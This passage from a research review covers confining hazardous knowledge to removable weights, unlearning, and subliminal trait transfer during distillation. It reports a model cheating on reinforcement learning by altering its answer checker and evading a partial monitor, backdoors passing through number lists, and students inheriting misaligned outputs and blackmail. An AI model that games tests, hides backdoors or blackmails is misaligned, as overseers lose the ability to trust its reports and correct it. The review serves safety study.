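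Interpreting the pieces would also take much more automation, because one pronoun involved 150 of them. Each VPD piece belongs to a single matrix, so researchers still have to group pieces that work together. The team's grouping method compares importances only at the same token, so it could miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reducing the task by decomposing a model only for text on a chosen subject, or by decomposing only the weight update from a fine-tuning run. The second approach would suit backdoors and emergent misalignment because it could split the update into parts according to their effect on the output instead of their strength. However, as with WeightWatch's audits, the trigger would have to appear in the text, or the backdoor's parts would look unneeded.

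## Hazardous knowledge: confining a capability to chosen weights during training

The knowledge that helps a biologist develop a vaccine can also help someone make a biological weapon. A developer may therefore want a model without that knowledge, or one version with it for vetted users and one without it for everyone else. Finding the weights that hold the knowledge in a finished model is difficult, and attempts often fail. Developers could instead choose the weights before training, direct the hazardous knowledge into them during training, and delete them afterwards.

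*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to confine a capability to chosen weights. The method extends the gradient masks described earlier by applying different masks to different training examples, so that developers can control which parts of the network learn from which data. The forward pass is unchanged.

Researchers tested routing on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing and deletion removed more than retraining without the labelled ones, but worsened performance on other stories. When all of them were labelled, retraining was the most robust method. After correction for the general damage, routing resisted later fine-tuning only about as well as RMU, a common method that scrambles a finished model's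 activations on a chosen topic.

In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the team routed updates for 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so the initial damage was not specific to biology. After the team briefly fine-tuned the model on general text and two of the biology texts, the increases fell to 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text. The biology increase was still 0.17 when the team left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the neurons had held more than knowledge of those words.

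### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They reserved 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every block, which together hold less than 2% of the model's weights. SGTM treats the training data in three ways.

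| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Normal | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | All weights |
| Labelled as other topics | Reserved weights set to zero | Other weights only |

For text on the target topic, SGTM computes all the gradients, then sets those of the ordinary weights to zero before the update. Text labelled as other topics trains the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

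Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations instead of weights. Training computes the gradients of earlier layers from those of later ones, so masking an activation's gradient also distorts updates elsewhere. Masking activations also lets the target text change the matrices that write each block's output. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, the earlier version finished training about as good as a filtered model was a fifth of the way through its training.

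### Comparison with filtering the data

The obvious alternative is to filter the hazardous text out of the training data. If the labels are perfect, SGTM cannot be expected to remove more hazardous knowledge than filtering does, but it may have an advantage when the filter misses some of the text.

To measure that advantage, the team trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more of the language than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed close to as much as a perfect filter would, but the model's English was only about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

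With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish without a mask. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. The team calls this ratio leakage. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

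The second experiment trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own classifier to sort articles by topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain some biology. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to perform equally well, so a high figure means a large loss of knowledge and a negative one means a gain.

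| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the compute saved by filtering went to training on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and at any given level of performance on related subjects it left less than either filter. But the weak filter also removed nearly all of it, and did much less damage to knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that the remainder matters because large models could learn something dangerous from the few examples a filter misses. That is plausible, but these models are too small to test it.

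The team then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biology by fine-tuning all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles. The model treated with RMU regained its original performance in 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models took 350. Those 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the biology in the whole dataset, so the fine-tuning was close to teaching the subject again.

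A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, when their general performance matched SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology knowledge returned faster in the first few steps, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models also resisted a larger attack of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

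### Why unlabelled examples drift to the reserved weights

Cloud and colleagues call the drift "absorption", and a model with two weights illustrates it. Suppose the model recalls a fact with strength a + b, where a is a reserved weight and b is an ordinary one. Both start at zero, and the correct strength is 1. Each example changes the weights it can update in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. Labelled examples update only a, while unlabelled ones update both equally.

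If a fifth of the examples are unlabelled and spread evenly through training, b grows a fifth as fast as a. Learning stops when a + b = 1, with a at 5/6 and b at 1/6, so deleting a removes most of the fact. If a filter discards the labelled examples instead, a model without reserved weights learns only through b, which reaches 1 given enough unlabelled examples.

In a real network, the reserved weights can also learn features that help predict related text. The error on that text then shrinks before the ordinary weights have learned much from it. Cloud and colleagues saw this when they routed only predictions of the word "California" to a single activation dimension. The words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

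Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring gradients relative to the size of the weights. Without any masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. In the ordinary weights, however, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The team suggests that the direction of the updates also matters, but has not tested this.

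### Unlearning after training

A developer who has already trained a model can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge and preserve the rest. Deeb and Roger define success strictly, requiring that the final weights carry no information about the removed fact. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning that date should not be predictably different.

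The methods they tested in 2024, mostly on Llama 3 8B, fell far short of this. They included raising the loss on the unwanted facts, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers. Fine-tuning on some of the facts brought back most of the others. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. Even when the team applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, facts about the dates of events were still recoverable.

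Facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from its original training. For two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy returned. Tests that plant facts by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look more permanent than it is.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an even simpler attack. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed, although those examples could not have taught the model the missing knowledge. The survey also partly explains why unlearning with NPO, another common method, can be reversed. NPO leaves the model at a point where small changes to the weights are enough to undo the unlearning. Brief fine-tuning also restored the harmful answers that Orgad and colleagues had pruned, and WeightWatch could often identify questions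 about a forgotten topic from the weight update.

### Making removal last

Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model's weights even when the model behaves almost exactly like one that never saw the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using two models with 100 million weights each, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

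Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first and then distilled the result into a fresh model, which made the removal much more durable. This costs almost as much as training again, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model,

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to erase. A larger α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

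The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a publicly released model. Its resistance to relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity improved, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. Testing that explanation would require a full-length run.

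Other researchers have changed the unlearning step. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method that targets minor components of the model's activations and leaves markedly lower accuracy on cybersecurity questions after a relearning attack. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. For every method tested, the whole-matrix version recovered less of the removed text than the usual version after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten data. The best one stayed close to a model that had never seen that text. This attack was mild compared with the one in the SGTM experiment, which used 92 million tokens.

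### Modules that developers can switch on and off

Removable weights could let a developer serve two versions of a model from one training run, but SGTM's standard settings are poorly suited to this. Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. With looser masking, the figure was 70% before deletion and 12% after.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed GRAM, a method for confining a capability to chosen weights during training. They added a small module to every MLP block for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their 800-million-weight models, text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module and updated the shared weights half the time. Switching the four modules on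 or off gives 16 versions of the model.

With complete labels, GRAM was about as good at removing knowledge as separately filtered models or LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model, although the adapters worked less well in combination. When half the data had no labels, GRAM removed more than either alternative. On the switched-off subjects, it performed as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the other two. Much of that 60% is probably general language ability, because in a test on children's stories, a filtered model reached 65% on a topic it had never seen.

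GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but those runs had complete labels, so they do not show whether GRAM's main advantage holds at larger sizes.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoided labelling topics. In each layer of a 1-billion-weight model, they gave every one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Other neurons were active for every article. Facts that appeared in many articles ended up in the shared neurons, and facts unique to one article ended up mostly in its own set. Switching off a set had nearly the same effect as retraining the model without that article. In these tests, the researchers supplied the right set for each question, but a public service would need a way to identify it.

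The same approach can confine a behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by altering the test that checked its answer. Their monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the cheating it caught, the model switched to another way of cheating on about 26% of attempts. They instead let flagged attempts update only a removable set of neurons. Deleting those neurons cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model still solved more puzzles than before training. The routing was necessary, because deleting the same neurons after training without it left cheating at about 22%.

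### Costs and limits

Except in the design by Ghosal and colleagues, a developer has to decide what is hazardous before training and label at least some of it. If a subject turns out to be dangerous after training, no weights have been set aside for it, and the developer has to resort to unlearning or retraining. Labels are also inaccurate in practice. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

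Confinement can also reduce general ability. SGTM's penalty of about 5% on general subjects would be expensive in a large training run. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used gradient masks to confine memorised passages and found that the resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one even before deletion. The longer the model trained, the more deletion harmed its performance on new text. Where a hazardous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no choice of weights that separates them cleanly.

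Deletion also doesn't protect against hazardous information in the prompt. A user could paste in a document and ask the model to explain or apply it. Filtered models have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to share it.

The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, and the largest SGTM model is about one-twentieth that size. Both teams measured knowledge mainly by how well the models predict text, and this measure may not reflect how much the models could help someone build a weapon. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. That training could give the shared weights some of the capability of a missing module.

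## Preferences passed through number lists: how behaviours move between models

Filtering and gradient routing both depend on recognising the text that teaches a capability. But a model can pick up some behaviours from text that shows no sign of them, if another model wrote it. This matters because developers often train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, in a process called distillation. They may first filter out answers that show behaviour they do not want to pass on.

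Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such filtering can fail. They used the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

### The owl experiment

The best-known teacher was GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt that began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The team gave it short lists of numbers to continue. They discarded the 23% to 38% of answers that were not plain lists in the requested format and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, without the system prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal in many ways. The original model named the owl about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy named it more than 60% of the time. Lists from a teacher without the prompt had no such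 effect.

The team had similar results with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or maths solutions instead of number lists. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the trait in the data. Putting the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them did not pass on the trait.

In a more worrying version of the experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The team also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students. One misaligned student's answer, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, became the headline of a news report by Hughes (2026).

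The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not change a student based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, although all three split text into the same tokens. The pattern in the lists seems to be specific to the model that wrote them, because changing the student should have mattered less if the lists contained a hidden reference to owls that any model could pick up.

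This same-base condition has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. The effect also seems fairly general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in seven new tasks and uses that generality to search for inherited traits nobody has identified in advance. Repeating the process over successive generations of students does not seem to amplify a trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits weakened or held steady, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

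### What one training step does to the weights

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a result that explains part of the effect. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's starting weights θ by a small shift d. For a given input, let f(θ) be the scores that the network outputs, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

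f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd.

The student trains to reduce half the squared gap between its own outputs and the teacher's. At the start that gap is Jd, and the gradient of the loss is −JᵀJd. One step against the gradient, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

s = ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with d tells us whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

d·s = η(Jd)·(Jd) = η|Jd|².

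Because a squared length is never negative, the student's step on any training input either points at least partly towards the teacher or is perpendicular to that direction.

Suppose the teacher acquired its preference for owls through one small gradient step on a loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text about loving owls. Then d = −ε∇L for some small ε, and the student's step changes its own L by about −(η/ε)|Jd|². So training on the numbers lowers the student's loss on the owl text unless Jd is zero.

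A network with two weights and one output shows how incomplete the transfer can be. Let J = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0). Then Jd = 1, and the student moves along (1, 1). This direction has an inner product of 1 with d, so the student moves towards the teacher, but at an angle of 45 degrees to d. With a step size of ½, the student's weights change by (½, ½). Its output now matches the teacher's exactly, so learning stops. The student's first weight has changed by half as much as the teacher's, and its second weight has changed although the teacher's did not. A trait that depended only on the first weight would therefore transfer at half strength, and one that depended on the difference between the two weights would not transfer.

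The result does not fully explain the owl experiment. It guarantees only that the student does not move away from the teacher. This is a weak guarantee because two unrelated directions in a model with billions of weights are almost perpendicular anyway, and it doesn't explain why 12% became 60%. The result also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full output scores, whereas the real students learned from sampled and filtered text. A teacher that has only a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so d is zero. The team did get the effect with teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal, but for prompted teachers the argument needs something else in place of d.

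In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to a simpler experiment from the original study. The teacher and student are small networks with ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits, plus some "ghost" outputs with no task. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. Although it trains on no digits or labels, it classifies digits much better than chance.

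Training on one set of outputs can affect the other because both depend on the network's hidden layers. Li and colleagues show that, for a single step, the change in the student's digit scores is proportional to MMᵀg, where g is the change in scores that would most improve the right answer and M measures how strongly the digit and ghost outputs depend on the same hidden weights. The inner product of g with MMᵀg is |Mᵀg|², which again cannot be negative. The rank of MMᵀ cannot exceed the number of ghost outputs, so having few ghost outputs limits how much can pass. Their experiments confirmed that more ghost outputs help and that a shared start is necessary.

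### What fails when the starting weights differ

If the two models start from different weights, they have different Jacobians, J_S for the student and J_T for the teacher. The trait changes the teacher's outputs by J_Td, and the student responds by moving along J_SᵀJ_Td. The inner product of this movement with d is

(J_Sd)·(J_Td),

which can be positive or negative. For example, let d = (1, 0) and J_T = (1, 1) as before, but let J_S = (−1, 1). The student now moves along (−1, 1), and the inner product is −1. It has come closer to the teacher's output by moving away from the teacher's change in weights. If the two Jacobians are unrelated, such movements should largely cancel over many inputs.

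The gap between the models' outputs also reflects every other difference between them, and their combined effect could easily be much larger than the trait's. If the architectures differ, the weights do not correspond at all, so the student has no direction d to move along.

### A steering vector passed from teacher to student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the model's activations. Their work suggests that this vector might replace d when the teacher has only a prompt. The one-step argument then applies, because adding a constant vector at some layer is the same as giving that layer a set of constant weights.

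This would also explain how numbers can carry a preference for cats. A "cat" vector changes what the model writes about animals, but it also slightly changes which digits the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the text about animals but leaves the changes in the digits. A student with the same base can predict those digits better by adding a similar vector to its own activations, which also gives it the preference for cats.

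To test this, Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector, the average difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. They also computed a student vector, the average change that fine-tuning produced in the student's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training, while for a student trained on neutral lists it stayed near 0.1. When the team removed the teacher vector from a prompted teacher's activations as it wrote the lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Steering an unprompted teacher with the vector was enough to transfer the trait.

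The evidence from the student is weaker. Resetting its activations along the student vector to their original values removed more than half of the acquired preference, which leaves a sizeable part unexplained. Blank and colleagues accept this and claim only that a single vector is the main cause.

The account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the stronger the preference steering alone could produce, the stronger the preference the student acquired (correlation of 0.752 in Qwen). Neither steering nor subliminal learning produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Students even learned to imitate random vectors, though these gave them no recognisable trait. Vectors did not help across models. Steering an OLMo model with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting number lists Qwen had written with the same traits.

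*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports a conflicting result. Students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers, the case Blank and colleagues mainly set out to explain, did not. The choice of model may partly explain the conflict, since this study used Gemma and Llama models, while Blank and colleagues had their clearest results with Qwen. The study also found that adding the same kind of random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. This fits the view that the signal depends on quirks of the weights that have no meaning.

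Whether the preference transfers also depends on the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues' students learned the number lists about as well with plain gradient descent as with Adam, the usual algorithm for language models, but they acquired the preference only with Adam. Under plain gradient descent, a small share of the LoRA weights had very large gradients and dominated every update. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, which let the weak but consistent signal for the preference build up. Another team has reported transfer with carefully tuned gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

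Earlier studies located the signal in the data instead, at positions where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. This suggests blocking particular tokens as a defence, but the studies did not explain how training on those digits changes the student.

### LoRA and familiar tokens

Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on number lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, it named the wolf in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and no rank produced it for dolphins. They suggest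 that the model could match the teacher's digits simply by memorising which ones are common, but that at some ranks it finds a solution entangled with the preference instead.

The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a rank-8 student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it named the wolf 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested this student only with Qwen's prompt would have missed the preference.

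They then switched the LoRA update on at some tokens and off at others. For cats and eagles, applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the preference, and applying it everywhere except that word removed the preference. The effect came mainly from MLP blocks in the first half of the network. At ranks below 64, the strongest singular-vector component of the update alone reproduced most of the effect. When the students had an empty system prompt, the formatting tokens that appear in every chat played the same role, and training without those tokens eliminated the effect.

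These findings are more compatible with the steering-vector account than the two titles suggest. If one piece of an update adds one direction to the model's activations whenever a familiar token appears, the result is close to a steering vector that the token turns on. Nief and colleagues have identified what turns it on, which also helps explain why the effect is so fragile.

Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA seems too strong, though. The small digit-classifying networks showed it without LoRA, and the one-step result does not depend on LoRA. The original GPT results are among the strongest, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA produced them. Even if the effect did require LoRA, it would still matter because many developers use LoRA.

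### Trait subspaces and the random seed

An older account, *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues, 2025), explains the same-base condition through activations. A random seed determines the weights from which a network starts training. Okatan and colleagues propose that a trait passes only if the student's activations align with the teacher's in the small subspace that carries the trait, however similar the activations are overall.

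Researchers trained a very small language model, the teacher, to give two labels to artificial sentences. The public label recorded whether two words were the same, and the private label was an arbitrary code unrelated to the public one. Student models learned only to match the teacher's public answers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the private label from the student's activations and recorded how far its accuracy exceeded the 50% expected by chance.

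| Student | Overall similarity to teacher | Similarity along trait direction | Accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, same data | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Same start, new data | 0.975 | 0.608 | 0.218 |
| Different start, same data | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.121 |
| Different start, new data | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

The first three rows fit the account, but the student in the last row does not. It was poorly aligned along the trait direction, yet its activations revealed the private label almost as well as the same-start students' activations did. In this small sample, overall similarity is at least as good a predictor as alignment along the trait direction.

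A more basic problem is that the "same start" students began as copies of the trained teacher, which already encoded the private label. The classifier's accuracy on the teacher was 0.219 above chance, about the same as on these students, so they may have kept the teacher's encoding. In the owl experiment, by contrast, the student started from the base model and had to acquire the preference. The idea that a shared start aligns the relevant directions is plausible and fits the one-step derivation, but the "same start" result is weak evidence for it.

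### Capabilities, a backdoor and cheating at chess

A preference for owls is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether more complex behaviours could pass between models in the same way. All its main experiments used Qwen models, with a teacher and student from the same base model.

In the hardest task, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. No model could have encountered this function before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. It then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, and the team removed all digits and task-related words from both. A second teacher learned to count letters and then wrote 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions. Two other teachers wrote only number lists. One had a backdoor that made it answer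 in French when the prompt contained a female name, and the other cheated at chess.

| What the teacher could do | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a random network (share of variation explained) | 0.27 (linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Count letters, with LoRA on all layers | 27.3% (original model) | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| Count letters, with LoRA on attention only | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
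| Answer in French after a female name | 0.0% (male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheat at chess | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The students never matched their teachers, but the changes went beyond preferences. In letter counting, a student trained on the original model's answers to the same ordinary instructions scored only 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher's training. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its own control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, which rules out lack of ability as the reason for the failure and makes this a clean example of the same-base condition.

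Some set-ups strongly favoured transfer. For the random network, the French backdoor and chess, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens instead of from the tokens it chose. This is closer to the one-step derivation, where the student matches the full outputs. A student trained on chosen tokens learned to answer the random-network questions in the right format, but its answers explained none of the variation. A backdoor passed through chosen tokens, but that student needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000 and peaked at 17.0%. For the main backdoor result, the team also kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher.

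To test the steering-vector account, Dubiński and colleagues optimised a vector at a single layer directly on labelled examples of the two capability tasks. This should have given the vector an advantage over the students, which never saw the tasks in training.

| Test | Best student | Best steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, familiar kind of input | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random network, every input shifted by a half | 0.29 | 0.11 |
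| Letter counting, counts of 0 to 10 | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counting, counts of 11 to 15 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

On familiar inputs, the vector and the students performed similarly. The vector matched the student on the random network. On letter counting, it beat the student with LoRA on all layers, which scored 44.1%, but the attention-only student did better. The results on unfamiliar inputs are stronger evidence that the students had learned something a single vector does not reproduce. A better vector may exist, and vectors at several layers might do more, but the simplest version of the account does not explain these capabilities.

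The other two behaviours are consistent with this explanation, because the teachers in the chess experiment and the 4.5-million-list backdoor experiment were also models with steering vectors. A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour because later layers can respond to it differently depending on the rest of the input. Steering vectors may therefore explain the transfer of many dispositions, including some complicated ones, but new skills require changes that depend more closely on the input.

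*Beyond Owls* cannot show whether LoRA is necessary, because every student used it. Nief and colleagues traced the wolf, cat and eagle preferences mainly to early MLP blocks, but in the best letter-counting student in *Beyond Owls*, only the attention weights could change. So no particular kind of weight seems to be necessary for subliminal learning in general. Where the trait ends up depends partly on which weights the developer allows to change.

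The trait-subspace account is harder to test here. The failure with Nemotron fits it, but also fits every other account that requires a shared starting point. None of the experiments measured whether the teacher's and student's activations aligned along a direction for letter counting.

### Finding one behaviour in two models

If traits pass easily only between models with a common base, a location found in one model may be of little use in another. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied what independently trained models have in common. Schiffman defines a core as a small subspace of a model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. To find cores, Schiffman looked for directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the model's answer is sensitive, then tested them by removing the core or by removing everything else.

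Schiffman trained three small models from different random seeds on sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the one before. Their weights had almost no similarity. Each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and these cores were nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04. But after the best linear mapping between models, the correlations between the cores averaged about 0.99, so the models had learned the same computation and stored it in different coordinates.

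Larger models show something similar for grammar. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, one direction largely controls whether a verb is singular or plural. In one test, reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman gave models from different families the same prompts, their positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94.

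A list of important weights from one model therefore doesn't identify the important weights in an independently trained model, even if both behave the same way. Researchers would have to run both models on the same inputs, match their activations, and use that match to translate the location from one model to the other. Schiffman did this for a task in which the model identifies who receives a drink from whom. A linear map of one model's computation, translated this way, predicted 60% of another model's response to an intervention. The second model's own map predicted 77%, and a scrambled translation predicted about 0%. Models with a common base mostly keep the same coordinates, which is presumably why Haseeb and Tahir could find the same attention heads in three misaligned fine-tunes.

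This also helps explain why owl lists don't transfer the preference between model families. Two families could both represent owls, and a suitable translation might match their directions for owls. But those directions would still have different side effects on digits, and the number lists contain only the side effects.

Cores are subspaces of activations, so finding matching ones does not identify the weights that produce them. Any competent language model also has to learn grammatical number, but two models need not store a preference for owls, or a hidden loyalty, in comparable ways. Removing a behaviour may also be harder than controlling it. When Schiffman kept training small models on modular arithmetic, the number of dimensions needed for the task stayed about the same, but the core grew from roughly 15 dimensions to 50 as the models added redundant copies of the computation. An edit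 that would disable a behaviour early in training might therefore fail later.

### Traits that Gemini students inherit

Training a model on number lists is artificial. Google DeepMind has studied inherited traits under more realistic conditions, in models trained on ordinary prompts and full answers. Its study *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The two groups had very similar results on safety tests, so most of Gemini's safety properties seem to come from these two early stages and not from later reinforcement learning.

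In June 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues followed this up in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They studied three traits: expressing distress when a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, doubting that the year is 2026, and using blackmail in a contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo, a model that does not show these traits, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different teacher models' answers to them.

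Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from the original OLMo data. Answers from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave results similar to OLMo's. Since the prompts were identical, the teachers' answers must have carried these two traits. Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched to the OLMo prompts, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

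The team then tried to remove date confusion by dropping the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. This had almost no effect, but keeping the prompts and using OLMo's answers to them removed the trait. Blackmail followed the same pattern when they dropped or replaced the answers to 540 prompts that involved role-play. One explanation is that dropping examples leaves the student to infer its behaviour from the teacher's remaining answers, whereas replacing them gives it examples of different behaviour. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, and OLMo's for the rest, was enough to increase blackmail.

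Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights. The students also showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they did not simply copy them. The inference is reasonable for the mechanism behind the owl lists, but it is not conclusive, given the reports of transfer between different models on broad sets of prompts. Full answers on many subjects also give a trait an easier route, because they can contain mild forms of it that a filter does not recognise.

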